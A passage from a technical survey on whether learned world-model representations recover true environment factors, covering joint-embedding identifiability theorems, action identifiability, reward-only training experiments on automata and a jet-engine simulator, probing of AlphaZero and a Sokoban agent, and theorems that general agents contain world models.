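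A bigger practical restriction is that the factors must change at similar rates. In the earlier video example, the arm's angle had a correlation of 0.9 between frames and the lamp's brightness had a correlation of 0.5. That difference was useful there because it ruled out rotations, but here it is harmful. The square of the arm's angle has a correlation of 0.81, which is higher than the lamp's. If training only requires uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance, a two-coordinate encoder gets a lower loss by representing the angle and its square than by representing the angle and the lamp. Klindt and colleagues saw this replacement in their runs. The lamp's correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to prevent it. Even then, training wouldn't rule out rotations, because the loss adds up the correlations of all coordinates and rotating them leaves the sum unchanged.

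Two arguments support assuming a Gaussian world. The Gaussian distribution assumes the least for a given mean and variance, and quantities that sum many small influences tend towards it. The paper calls these arguments rather than evidence. They seem reasonable for something like the overall brightness of a cluttered scene, but much less so for a door that is either open or shut, or a joint that spends most of its time at one of its limits. Independence is also a strong assumption, since objects in real scenes push, hide and follow one another.

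### What happened in the experiments

The largest set of simulations used between 2 and 4,096 Gaussian factors, mixed by an invertible network. A linear readout of the raw observations explained 73% to 78% of the variance in the factors. After LeJEPA training, a linear readout of the representation explained more than 99.9% for every number of factors up to 2,048. With 4,096 factors, the readout explained only 66% when each training batch had 256 examples, but more than 99.9% when each had 1,024.

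In these runs, the encoder's architecture mirrored the inverse of the mixing network, so the results mainly show that training finds the solution when the encoder can easily express it. A general-purpose network did nearly as well, at 98.7%, on a smaller problem with eight factors. The balance between the two parts of the loss mattered more than the architecture. When the Gaussian term had half the total weight, the representation became Gaussian, but the factors could not be recovered from it.

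The theorems also assume that the encoder has as many coordinates as the world has factors. With eight factors and four coordinates, the readout explained 49% of the variance, because the encoder kept a four-dimensional part of the state and dropped the rest. In the spiral world, with two factors and four coordinates, a linear readout still recovered 93% of the factors' variance, but the factors linearly explained only 64% of the representation. The extra coordinates encoded nonlinear functions of the factors, which an investigator could mistake for additional features of the world.

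The most informative test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the experimenters drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process, linear recovery rose from 67% of the variance at ρ = 0.3 to 95% at ρ = 0.9. They then took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm. With consecutive frames, a linear readout explained 71% of the variance in the shoulder angle and none of the variance in the wrist angle. Recovery was best with frames eight steps apart, at 80% for the shoulder and 78% for the wrist, but the true angles still explained only half of the variance in the representation.

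The controller's data broke several assumptions at once: the wrist angle clustered around two positions, the joints moved at different rates, and the shoulder could turn past a full circle. The evaluation images came from the Gaussian distribution in both conditions, so some of the deficit may reflect the shift in distribution between training and testing. Still, the two conditions used the same physical system and renderer, and differed only in how the arm moved during data collection.

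The true factors behind natural photographs are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues used human annotations of properties such as pose, color and background. Averaged over the nine properties with enough examples, linear probes reached 67.7% accuracy on LeJEPA's representation, compared with 58.9% and 62.8% for two rival methods trained on the same images, 54.5% for an untrained network, and 50% for chance. LeJEPA's accuracy is modest, and it shows only that the properties can be partly decoded from the representation, not that the true factors were recovered. The comparison may also slightly favor LeJEPA, because compressing all representations to 64 dimensions discarded a larger share of the two rivals' representations.

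### What a rotation is good enough for

A rotated state can still support planning. Theorem 4 covers a planner that chooses a sequence of actions to minimize a total cost. If h(z) = Qz and the cost doesn't change when the state rotates, then planning in the learned coordinates gives the same actions at the same cost as planning in the true ones. Distance to a goal is one such cost, as long as the goal is encoded with the same encoder as the state.

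A penalty on one named factor does not qualify. Suppose an engineer wants to keep the arm near its average angle and penalizes the square of the first learned coordinate. In the earlier 45° example, the raised arm under a dim lamp would incur no penalty.

Klindt and colleagues tested the goal-reaching case by drawing a straight line between the representations of a start image and a goal image, finding the nearest stored image at each step, and measuring how far the joints would travel. Over 30 pairs, paths from the encoder trained on Gaussian data were statistically indistinguishable from paths based on the true joint angles. The encoder trained on the controller's data produced longer, curved paths. The test covered only the geometry of the representation, and the theorem likewise assumes that the planner knows what each action does.

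### What actions add

Learning the effect of actions is a separate identification problem. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study a state that follows z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where a is the action and A and B are unknown matrices. A behavior policy chooses the actions during data collection. The learner jointly trains an encoder and a predictor that maps the current representation and action to the expected next representation.

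The guarantee depends on two margins. The representation margin is λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)², where R is the covariance of the predictable part of the next state, Az + Ba, and λ_min and λ_max are its smallest and largest eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue is the predictable share of variance in the least predictable direction. The square of the largest is an upper bound on the predictable share of any curved feature. If the two directions of a state are 60% and 50% predictable, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. If the weaker direction is only 30% predictable, the margin is 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, and the guarantee no longer holds.

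The transition margin is the smallest variance, in any direction, that remains in the actions once the state is known. When both margins are positive, every optimal solution recovers the state up to a rotation, and it recovers the effects of state and action in the same rotated coordinates.

A one-dimensional example shows why the actions must vary in ways the state doesn't determine. Suppose the true rule is z′ = 0.5z + 0.3a + noise, and the controller always sets a = z. The expected next state is then 0.8z throughout the data. The predictors 0.5z + 0.3a, 0.8z and 0.8a all match this exactly, although the second ignores the action and the third ignores the state. If a planner evaluates a = −z, they predict 0.2z, 0.8z and −0.8z. No amount of data from this controller would show which is right.

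Adding a little randomness to the actions solves this problem in principle, but may not in practice. If the random part has variance σ², some predictor has an error of δ on the controller's own behavior and δ/σ² on actions that vary freely around it. With σ = 0.1, that predictor can have an error of 0.01 on familiar behavior and 1 on unfamiliar actions. This is a worst-case construction, and training need not find that predictor. But Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend in simulations with two-dimensional states. With no randomness, predictions were accurate for the controller's usual actions and poor for others, and plans based on them ended far from their goals. The planning error nearly vanished as the actions became more varied. Recovery of the state, by contrast, changed smoothly as the representation margin passed through zero, so a negative margin doesn't mean that recovery fails.

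The assumptions are again narrow: linear dynamics, observations that reveal the full state, and jointly Gaussian states and actions. The problem with uninformative actions doesn't depend on these assumptions, since it appears even when the learner sees the true state directly. It is also likely to be common, because a well-trained controller tends to act in nearly the same way each time it is in the same situation. Low prediction error on recordings of such a controller is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what other actions would do.

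### Removing the rotation with footprints

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the way observations depend on the factors to resolve the remaining rotation. It defines a factor's footprint as the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that the factor affects. Rotating two factors gives each new coordinate the combined footprint of both, so the true coordinates should have the fewest dependencies.

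If two true factors, z₁ and z₂, produce the measurements x₁ = z₁ + z₂² and x₂ = z₂, there are three dependencies between factors and measurements, because z₁ affects only x₁ and z₂ affects both. If the factors are rotated by 45°, each new coordinate affects both measurements, so there are four dependencies.

The theorem assumes that training has recovered the true factors up to a rotation, and it adds two conditions. Structural Diversity requires every factor to have a different footprint, although one footprint may contain another. No-cancellation requires that mixing factors never makes a dependency disappear by coincidence. For example, if the first measurement were z₁ + z₂ instead, it would depend on a single coordinate after the 45° rotation, and both descriptions would have three dependencies. When the conditions hold, minimizing the number of dependencies recovers each factor up to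 order and sign.

The method uses local regression around many sample points to estimate how the observations change with a trained representation, then searches for the rotation of the representation that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects. It requires the raw observations but no labels or decoder.

Structural Diversity is milder than earlier sparsity conditions. It allows a lamp that brightens every pixel alongside an arm that affects only some of them. But the lamp's brightness and the camera's exposure would both affect every pixel, so dependencies alone could not separate them. Moving objects can also violate the condition, because a factor's footprint includes every pixel it affects in any possible scene. If two cups can each stand anywhere on a table, their positions have the same footprint, and the condition fails for raw images. The practical method might still separate the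 cups, since it measures dependencies locally, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

In simulations, Zheng and colleagues recovered individual factors almost perfectly whenever the factors' footprints differed, even by one observed variable. When two factors had identical footprints, the method recovered the plane they span but not the individual factors. On rendered scenes, it matched a rotation fitted with the true labels, while standard rotation methods that use only the representation left the factors mixed. All the benchmarks were simulated or rendered. On one set of rendered shapes, training had only partly achieved linear recovery before the rotation, which limited how much the rotation could help.

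### Factors that are sparse or never negative

The axes can also be fixed by giving up Gaussian factors altogether. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, do this for supervised classification, where a network learns from labels, so their results don't directly concern learning by prediction. They assume that the probability of each class y is proportional to exp(w_y·z), for some vector of weights w_y. The network predicts it as proportional to exp(u_y·h(z)), where u_y contains its own output weights. If the predicted probabilities are right, then for any two classes

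(u_y − u_y′)·h(z) = (w_y − w_y′)·z.

The right side is linear in z, so the part of the representation that affects the predictions must also be linear in z. This requires at least as many neurons as there are independent directions in the class weights. With fewer neurons, the best representation is generally nonlinear in z.

Individual factors emerge if neither the factors nor the neurons' activations can be negative. The 45° rotation is then impossible, because (z₂ − z₁)/√2 is negative whenever z₁ is larger than z₂. A sum such as z₁ + z₂ is still allowed, so a further condition favors low energy, meaning a small average squared activation, for a fixed amount of variance within each class. If both factors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a neuron that tracks one factor has energy 2 and variance 1, while a neuron that tracks their sum has energy 6 and variance 2. Mixing therefore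 takes 3 units of energy per unit of variance instead of 2. At the optimum, each neuron tracks one factor, up to scale.

The full theorem also requires exactly as many neurons as factors, equally common classes, exponential distributions within each class, and the same entropy for every class. Zhou and Klindt found that moderate violations of the distributional assumptions did little harm, but that allowing factors to be negative substantially degraded the alignment. That limits the result to quantities with a natural zero, such as how much of something is present, and rules out angles and positions relative to a center. These conditions also can't be added to LeJEPA's guarantee, because exponential factors aren't Gaussian and Theorem 2 excludes them.

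A second result covers worlds with more factors than the labels can distinguish directly, as long as only a few are active at once. Suppose three factors produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each multiplied by the factor's value. The activation (2, 2) must come from the third factor if only one can be active at a time, but it could also come from the first and second together if two can be active. In general, with at most k active factors, the theorem requires any 2k activation directions to be linearly independent.

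The guarantee assumes the directions are already known. When Zhou and Klindt had an algorithm learn them from simulated activations, the average one-to-one correlation with the true factors was about 0.86 when one factor was active and fell markedly as more became active.

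## What does training on reward alone leave in a representation?

The guarantees so far come from training signals that depend on the observations themselves. When an agent learns from reward alone, nothing in its training requires its representation to match the factors that generate its observations. Theory can show which distinctions such an agent may drop without losing reward, but experiments are needed to show whether real agents drop them.

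### Different worlds with the same values

Suppose a small maze has an upper and a lower corridor, each three cells long, and both lead east to the same goal cell. The agent can step east or west, and a step into a wall leaves it in place. It receives a reward of 1 for the step it takes from the goal cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal cell has a value of 1, and each step away from it multiplies the value by 0.9. The west end of each corridor is three steps from the goal, so both have a value of 0.9³ = 0.729.

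The best action is east in both corridors, so an agent can represent each cell by its distance from the goal, ignore which corridor it is in, and lose no reward. This requires the merged cells to share a best action as well as a value. If the goal were in the middle of one long corridor, the cells three steps to either side would also be worth 0.729, but the agent would have to go east from one and west from the other. A network that chooses actions would therefore have to distinguish those two cells, although one that only estimates values could merge them.

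The values also don't determine how the maze is connected. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that the values in such a maze show whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant cells it leads to.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise for agents that plan with a learned model, meaning a set of expected rewards and transition probabilities. For a policy π and any function v of the state, a model gives the Bellman update

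(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where the policy determines the action a and the model determines the reward and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

A false model of the maze could have a step east from the west end of the upper corridor land the agent in the middle of the lower corridor instead of the upper one. Both middle cells have a value of 0.81, so the update is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 in the true model and the false one. If the optimal value function is the only function in the set, the two models are value equivalent for every policy.

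Adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models. A second task with its goal inside the upper corridor would give the two middle cells different values, which would rule out the false model. Grimm and colleagues proved that in a finite environment with known rewards, only the true transitions remain once there are as many independent policies as actions and as many independent functions as states. For this maze, that means two policies and eight functions, counting the end of the episode as a state.

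They regard the freedom to use a false model as an advantage, because a planner with limited capacity can devote it to whatever affects values. They also argue that the principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. But the same freedom means that someone inspecting the planner's model may not be able to read the layout of the maze from it.

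### States that behave alike

Bisimulation is a stricter criterion for merging states. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) uses this standard definition. Someone who saw only the rewards could never tell two bisimilar states apart, whatever sequence of actions they tried. The matching cells of the two corridors are bisimilar.

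If the lower corridor now has a trapdoor, so that stepping west from its last cell ends the episode without reward, the best action is still east and both end cells are still worth 0.729. But the two cells are no longer bisimilar, because an agent that steps west can turn back and reach the goal in the upper corridor but not in the lower one. *MICo* (2021), which proposes a related measure of similarity, also makes the general point that bisimulation metrics capture information about the environment that value functions leave out.

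A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states s and t:

d(s, t) = maxₐ { (1 − c) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) }.

Here c is a weight between 0 and 1, and W is the least average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. With c = 0.9, the distance between the upper end cell and a finished episode is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073. Stepping west from the upper end cell leaves the agent where it is, while stepping west from the lower end cell finishes the episode, so the two end cells are 0.9 × 0.073 = 0.066 apart.

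Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained encoders so that distances between representations matched a version of this metric that considers only the current policy's actions. Once the policy always goes east, that version puts the two end cells at distance zero again, and the trapdoor can disappear from the representation. In simulated control tasks with unrelated videos playing in the background, their method was much more robust than methods that reconstruct the image. In a simulated highway drive, the representation became insensitive to clouds, weather and time of day. The method was designed to do this and adds its own loss, so it isn't reward-only training, but it suggests what a representation built around reward would keep. Such a representation may even keep too little for control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations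 in Reinforcement Learning* that the conventional metric can't represent some important distinctions because it defines the difference in reward imprecisely.

An agent may still keep information about the corridor and the trapdoor. A network that keeps it earns the same reward as one that discards it, so whether it is kept depends on the architecture, the training method and the order in which the agent learns things.

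### Two expectations

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, describes two opposing views of what an agent learns from reward alone. The first is that an agent that maximizes reward will acquire a good internal model as a by-product, because it could not act well without one. The second is that reward pushes a representation towards the minimum the policy needs, and a faithful model of the world has to come from predicting observations.

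On both views, an agent that acts differently in two situations must differ internally between them. The disagreement is about how much of the world a typical task requires an agent to distinguish. A separate question is whether training on reward teaches the agent even the distinctions that the task requires. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a set of small artificial tasks.

### Hidden automata

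Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer finite automata, machines with a few internal states and a fixed rule for how each symbol changes the state. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, there is a one-half chance that the agent gets to choose the symbol; otherwise, the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control, and how much time remains, but not the state. The reward is 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state (for parity, an even count) and 0 otherwise.

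The symbols the agent has seen determine the state exactly, but the agent has to learn to compute the state and remember it.

Because the automaton is known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate and divide the agent's rate by it. For parity, the last symbol is random half the time, and the count then ends even with probability one half, whatever came before. The other half of the time, the agent picks the last symbol and can always succeed if it knows the running parity. The best rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so its scaled reward is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. No agent can beat 0.67 without some information about the running parity.

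Allchin then used a linear probe to predict the true state from the network's features on held-out episodes of the agent's own play. He reports the probe gap, which is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. He also trained the same kind of network with the true states as labels. With these labels, a GRU, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if a GRU agent doesn't represent the state, the cause is its training, not the network's capacity.

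Before running the main comparison, Allchin wrote down that some early failures could have come from either a weak optimizer or the sparse reward itself. He then tested two optimizers, A2C and PPO, each with two ways of assigning credit. A2C is a basic method for adjusting a policy towards actions that preceded high reward, and PPO is a stronger and more widely used one. "Broadcast" credit gives every step the final reward in full, while discounted credit gives earlier steps less. The second task is to decide whether a binary number is divisible by three, so its state is the remainder.

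| GRU agent | Parity: scaled reward | Parity: probe gap | Remainder by 3: scaled reward | Remainder by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Training with true states | – | 0.46 | – | 0.60 |

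The optimizer mattered more than the credit scheme, although the five runs in each cell varied widely. With PPO on parity, a scaled reward of 0.80 corresponds to success in 60% of episodes. The agents therefore chose the right last symbol about 70% of the time when they had the choice, so they had learned something about the count, but not reliably.

Allchin also trained A2C with broadcast credit for five times as long. On the remainder task, the scaled reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, the reward stayed at 0.67 and the probe gap at 0.02 throughout.

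A likely reason is that randomness hides the effect of early actions. If even one later symbol is random, even and odd become equally likely at the end, and the reward carries no information about the earlier choice. An action ten steps before the end affects the result only if the agent controls all ten later steps, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. Allchin proved a bound of this kind for automata that never merge states. The bound assumes that the agent's later actions don't depend on its earlier choice or on the symbols that follow, which is roughly true of an untrained agent but not of one that already tracks the count. He presents the bound as a candidate explanation, not a proof that learning is impossible.

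Larger counters were also harder. Allchin measured how much state PPO recovered by comparing its probe gap with that of an agent given an extra loss for predicting the true state. PPO's gap was 99% as large as that agent's for remainders by 3, between 52% and 61% for 5, 7 and 9, and 31% for 11. It was 83% for remainders by 2, a special case because the remainder depends only on the last symbol.

### Missing state and poor control

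That special case suggested a warning sign that can be checked without training, namely that the task is a permutation automaton. In such an automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity is one, since a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged, so the effect of an early symbol never disappears from the state. If only the last symbol matters, each new symbol erases the effect of earlier ones, so a short memory is enough.

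Allchin tested the idea on 153 newly generated automata and counted the probe as failing when it recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. It failed for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. A nonlinear probe also failed on 103 of those 106 automata, and the pattern was similar for thresholds from 30% to 70%. He also merged states with the same optimal values and actions for every amount of remaining time, in case the test required distinctions that control didn't need, and no automaton changed category. The failure rates don't apply to automata in general, because he selected the sample to include many hard cases. Some permutation automata were learnable, including the remainder-by-three task.

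A perception gap occurs when the network could represent the state but the trained agent doesn't. In a planning gap, the probe finds the state but the agent still controls badly. One example is a task in which the sequence must end in 1000, where the probe gap was 0.62 but the scaled reward was only 0.41. Reward was also poor on a product-barcode checksum with 20 states, but the probe gap was 0.03. Reward alone could not distinguish the two problems. Across nine tasks with clearly suboptimal reward, the probe gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

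An agent with a planning gap may still use the state. On a similar task, where the sequence must end in 101, Allchin edited the network's activations along the direction of the decoded state. The agent's action changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. The edits had an effect in three of the five runs, so some of the agents did use the decoded state, though not well enough to close the planning gap.

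Agents rarely earned high reward without learning the state. Among the 106 automata with perception gaps, the median scaled reward was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. In most of these cases, the agent had learned neither the state nor good control. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that training on reward can fail to produce a needed representation, but much weaker evidence that successful agents lack one.

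A small test with language models supports the same conclusion. Allchin trained Qwen2.5, an openly available model, to control a remainder-by-seven counter over eight symbols. Before this training, a linear probe already read the state with 0.87 accuracy, where chance was at most 0.20. Five of the six runs briefly came close to the best possible reward, but four of those then fell below random play. He probed two of these collapsed runs and could still decode the state. No run combined high reward with a probe at chance, which makes sense because the model had already learned much of the necessary representation from text prediction.

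### A faint signal in the observations

The counters improved sharply when the observations revealed a little about the state. Allchin added an extra symbol at each step to the remainder-by-five task, which has five states. The symbol was chosen to identify the current state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. If there is one symbol for each state, it matches the state 28% of the time, compared with 20% for pure noise. He also added a loss for predicting the extra symbol before it appeared, which doesn't require state labels.

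When the extra symbol was pure noise, the scaled reward was 0.50 and the probe gap was 0.14. With the faint signal but no prediction loss, they were 0.90 and 0.38. Adding the loss raised them to 0.93 and 0.47, which matched the agent trained on the true state. Most of the improvement therefore came from the signal, though the loss helped more on longer episodes, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

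Prediction also didn't help when the target was unrelated to the state. On parity and the remainder-by-three task, adding a loss for predicting the ordinary symbols gave no benefit and could lower the reward. The environment draws these symbols independently of the state, so an agent doesn't need the count to predict them.

Allchin also changed the remainder-by-five task by giving the agent an action that leaves the state unchanged. This raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.89, but the probe gap only from 0.17 to 0.27. An agent with this action can wait once it reaches the accepting state, so it plausibly needs to recognize that state but can represent the other four less precisely.

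### Fouling and wear

Allchin's tasks mostly reward an agent for knowing the state. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* studies a setting where some of the state matters less to the policy. Its simulator, TurboSens, models a jet engine with two kinds of hidden condition, wear and fouling. Wear builds up slowly. Fouling is a layer of dust and deposits that masks the wear in the sensor readings and is periodically removed by the agent's maintenance actions. The simulator exposes the true values of both, so the researchers could probe each encoder for them directly.

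An agent trained with PPO tracked engine fouling, which its policy had to respond to, and discarded the underlying wear. An encoder trained by joint-embedding prediction, the method of the previous section, recovered wear better but was insensitive to fouling. This fits the method's tendency to recover slowly changing features, since wear drifts, while fouling builds up and then vanishes when the agent cleans the engine.

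This is a clearer example of discarding than anything in the automata. The PPO agent did its job despite losing track of wear, so its reward alone would not have revealed the loss. Prediction didn't give a complete picture of the engine either, which counts against the simple version of the view that observations alone produce a faithful model.

The researchers then trained the encoder by prediction, froze it, and trained a policy on top of it with PPO. This combination matched the reward of ordinary PPO on the default task and recovered wear better, and the same encoder could serve other tasks. The result raises a question about the claimed insensitivity to fouling, because a policy can't respond to information it never receives. Either the frozen encoder kept enough information about fouling, or the policy got it some other way, or the default reward depends on fouling less than the PPO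 agent's representation suggests.

In *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, Campese and Moschitti trained a joint-embedding encoder on recorded play of the video game Pokémon Red, froze it, and then trained a policy with PPO. From 48 new starting positions, the policy with the frozen encoder got two to eight times as much reward as the alternatives, including one in which PPO kept adjusting the whole encoder. This suggests that adjusting an encoder for reward can make it less useful in unfamiliar situations. Because the comparison is about reward, it doesn't show which features of the game the encoder recovered.

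### Chess concepts and Sokoban plans

Some agents that never trained on human examples have rich and recognizable representations. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed its network for human chess concepts, such as whether a player has a passed pawn, how mobile the pieces are, and an overall evaluation of the position. They ran sparse linear probes, which may use only a few activations, on every block of the network at many points in training.

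Probes could decode many chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, often more accurately than from its input. Since the input already contains the whole board, this higher accuracy means the network had partly computed the concepts. They emerged in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, material best explained AlphaZero's evaluations, and king safety and mobility became important later.

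The probes generally recovered the concepts only partially, and McGrath and colleagues note that their method measures correlation, not causation. People also chose the list of concepts, so it could not reveal what else the network represented. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched for concepts without such a list and found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions to test whether people could learn the new concepts.

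In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent, called DRC, has no explicit model of the game. The researchers probed for concepts that a planner would need and traced how plans formed in the agent's activations. Intervening on those plans changed the agent's behavior, which is causal evidence that it uses them. The plans emerged at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The agent's planning procedure resembled a search that works forwards and backwards in parallel.

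These results rule out the strong claim that training without human examples or a prediction loss leaves only reflexes. They are compatible with the claim that training on reward keeps what the policy needs, because in both games the policy needs a lot. The position of almost any chess piece can decide a game, and a box pushed into a corner can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable. Neither study tested whether the agent had kept information that made no difference to winning, and the engine's wear was close to being that kind of information.

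The games also make learning easier than Allchin's counters do. Both show the full state on the board, so the agent has to compute useful functions of what it sees but doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden quantity from a long history. The games also give more feedback. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the result of the game and to imitate a search that looks ahead using the exact rules of chess, so it gets a detailed training signal for every position. The usual version of Sokoban gives a reward for each box pushed onto a target square. The automata give only one reward, at the end of a series of partly random events.

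Allchin's experiments partly support both explanations. On the remainder-by-five task, giving the agent a faint view of the state restored the state's representation. On parity, an extra reward based on the calculated value of the hidden state raised the probe gap to 0.30, about as high as training the agent to predict the state did. But no study has varied visibility, feedback and relevance in one environment, so their relative importance is unknown. The standards of success also differ, since a chess probe succeeds if it finds one concept among many, while Allchin's probe has to identify the complete state.

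### What theory guarantees about the relevant part

If a task depends on only some of the true factors, recovering those may be enough. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this is possible. The result is the full version of one in their workshop paper, *Provably Learning Task-Relevant World Representation*. They consider a model that accounts completely for the observations and for a task variable u(z), a function of the true factors z.

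When training doesn't favor simplicity, the task variable depends on at least as many learned coordinates as it does true factors. In the robot room, for example, a task that depends only on the arm's angle depends on both learned coordinates if the representation is rotated by 45°.

The main theorem adds the condition that the learned model has no more dependencies between coordinates and tasks than the true model. The coordinates that a task uses are then an invertible function of only the factors the task depends on. The rotated solution has two dependencies and the true one has one, so this condition excludes it. The theorem also requires the task's sensitivity to its factors to vary enough between states, which Zheng, Feng and colleagues expect of almost any realistic nonlinear task.

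In simulations where one fifth of the factors were relevant, the learned task coordinates predicted the relevant factors well and the irrelevant ones poorly. The researchers also used generated pictures of cats, with tasks based on attributes such as wearing a hat or glasses. Without the penalty on dependencies, irrelevant properties such as color became mixed up with the tasks. The researchers judged this by looking at the pictures, since the true factors were unknown.

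The guarantee covers the relevant factors as a group, so if a task depends on both the angle and the brightness, the representation may mix the two. The guarantee also puts little constraint on the remaining coordinates. If only the angle matters, the learned pair could be z₁ and z₂ + z₁², which isolates the angle but not the brightness.

Reward-only training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it never requires the model to account for the observations. Even if a model of the jet engine did meet them, and its task depended on fouling but not on wear, the theorem would guarantee only that the coordinates for fouling are free of wear. The coordinates for wear could still also depend on fouling.

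## Does training on many goals force an agent to learn its environment?

If a second goal is placed inside one corridor of the maze, an agent can no longer treat the two corridors as the same. Each additional goal can make another distinction matter, so an agent that does well on enough goals must encode a lot of information about how its environment works. Recent theorems make this precise, and their proofs show how to extract the environment's transition probabilities from either the agent's choices or the values it assigns to actions.

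### Choices as bets

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents in an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the state fully, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A failure rate of δ means that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

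Suppose a robot arm grasps a cup successfully with probability p, and a researcher wants to learn p from the arm's policy. The researcher gives the arm the goal of either turning left first and then succeeding in at most k of 50 grasps, or turning right first and then succeeding in more than k. The arm must return to the cup after each grasp. It can't influence how many grasps succeed, so its only decision is which way to turn first, and the better choice depends on p.

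If p is 0.5, the chance of at most 30 successes is about 94%, so a competent agent turns left when k is 30 and right when k is 20. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is 25, and dividing by the 50 trials gives an estimate of 0.5 for p. The researcher only needs to see the agent's first action for each k.

An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. Theorem 1 bounds the resulting error in the estimate p̂:

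|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each grasp takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and one for the outcome, and the opening turn adds another, so the depth is 101. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the bound is √(0.5/96), or about 0.07.

The bound is loose in this case. At k = 24, turning left succeeds with probability 0.444 and turning right with probability 0.556. Turning left would give the agent only 80% of the best possible chance, which a failure rate of 0.04 doesn't allow. The agent must therefore switch at exactly 25, so the estimate has no error.

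Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. At δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.22 at depth 101 and falls to 0.07 at depth 961. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with any success at long goals must have learned an accurate model, and that no "model-free" route to general agents avoids this.

Depth is essential to the result. Theorem 2 covers an agent that is optimal for goals that must come true immediately after its first action. It picks the more reliable of two grips, but it makes the same choice whether their success rates are 90% and 10% or 60% and 50%, so its choices place no useful bound on any single transition probability.

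The result also differs from the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that a good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, so a controller that always took the same action could qualify.

They tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. The worst-case assumption may therefore be stronger than necessary, although the environment was very small.

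### Solving for the transitions

Letcher and colleagues start from an agent's values. These contain more information than its choices, so simple goals can be enough. The action value Q(s, a, g) is the total discounted reward the agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For each possible next state s′, let

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g),

which is the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of being there. The Bellman equation then becomes

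Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a) M(s′, g),

where the sum runs over all next states. Q-learning, a standard training method, uses experience of the environment to find Q. Here Q, the rewards and the policy are known, and the transition probabilities P are the unknowns. If M has one row for each goal and one column for each state, the equation for each state and action is the linear system MP = Q.

*P-learning*, their extraction method, starts from a guess for P and repeatedly corrects it:

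P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q),

where α is the step size. In large or continuous environments, a neural network represents P and training reduces the same mismatch.

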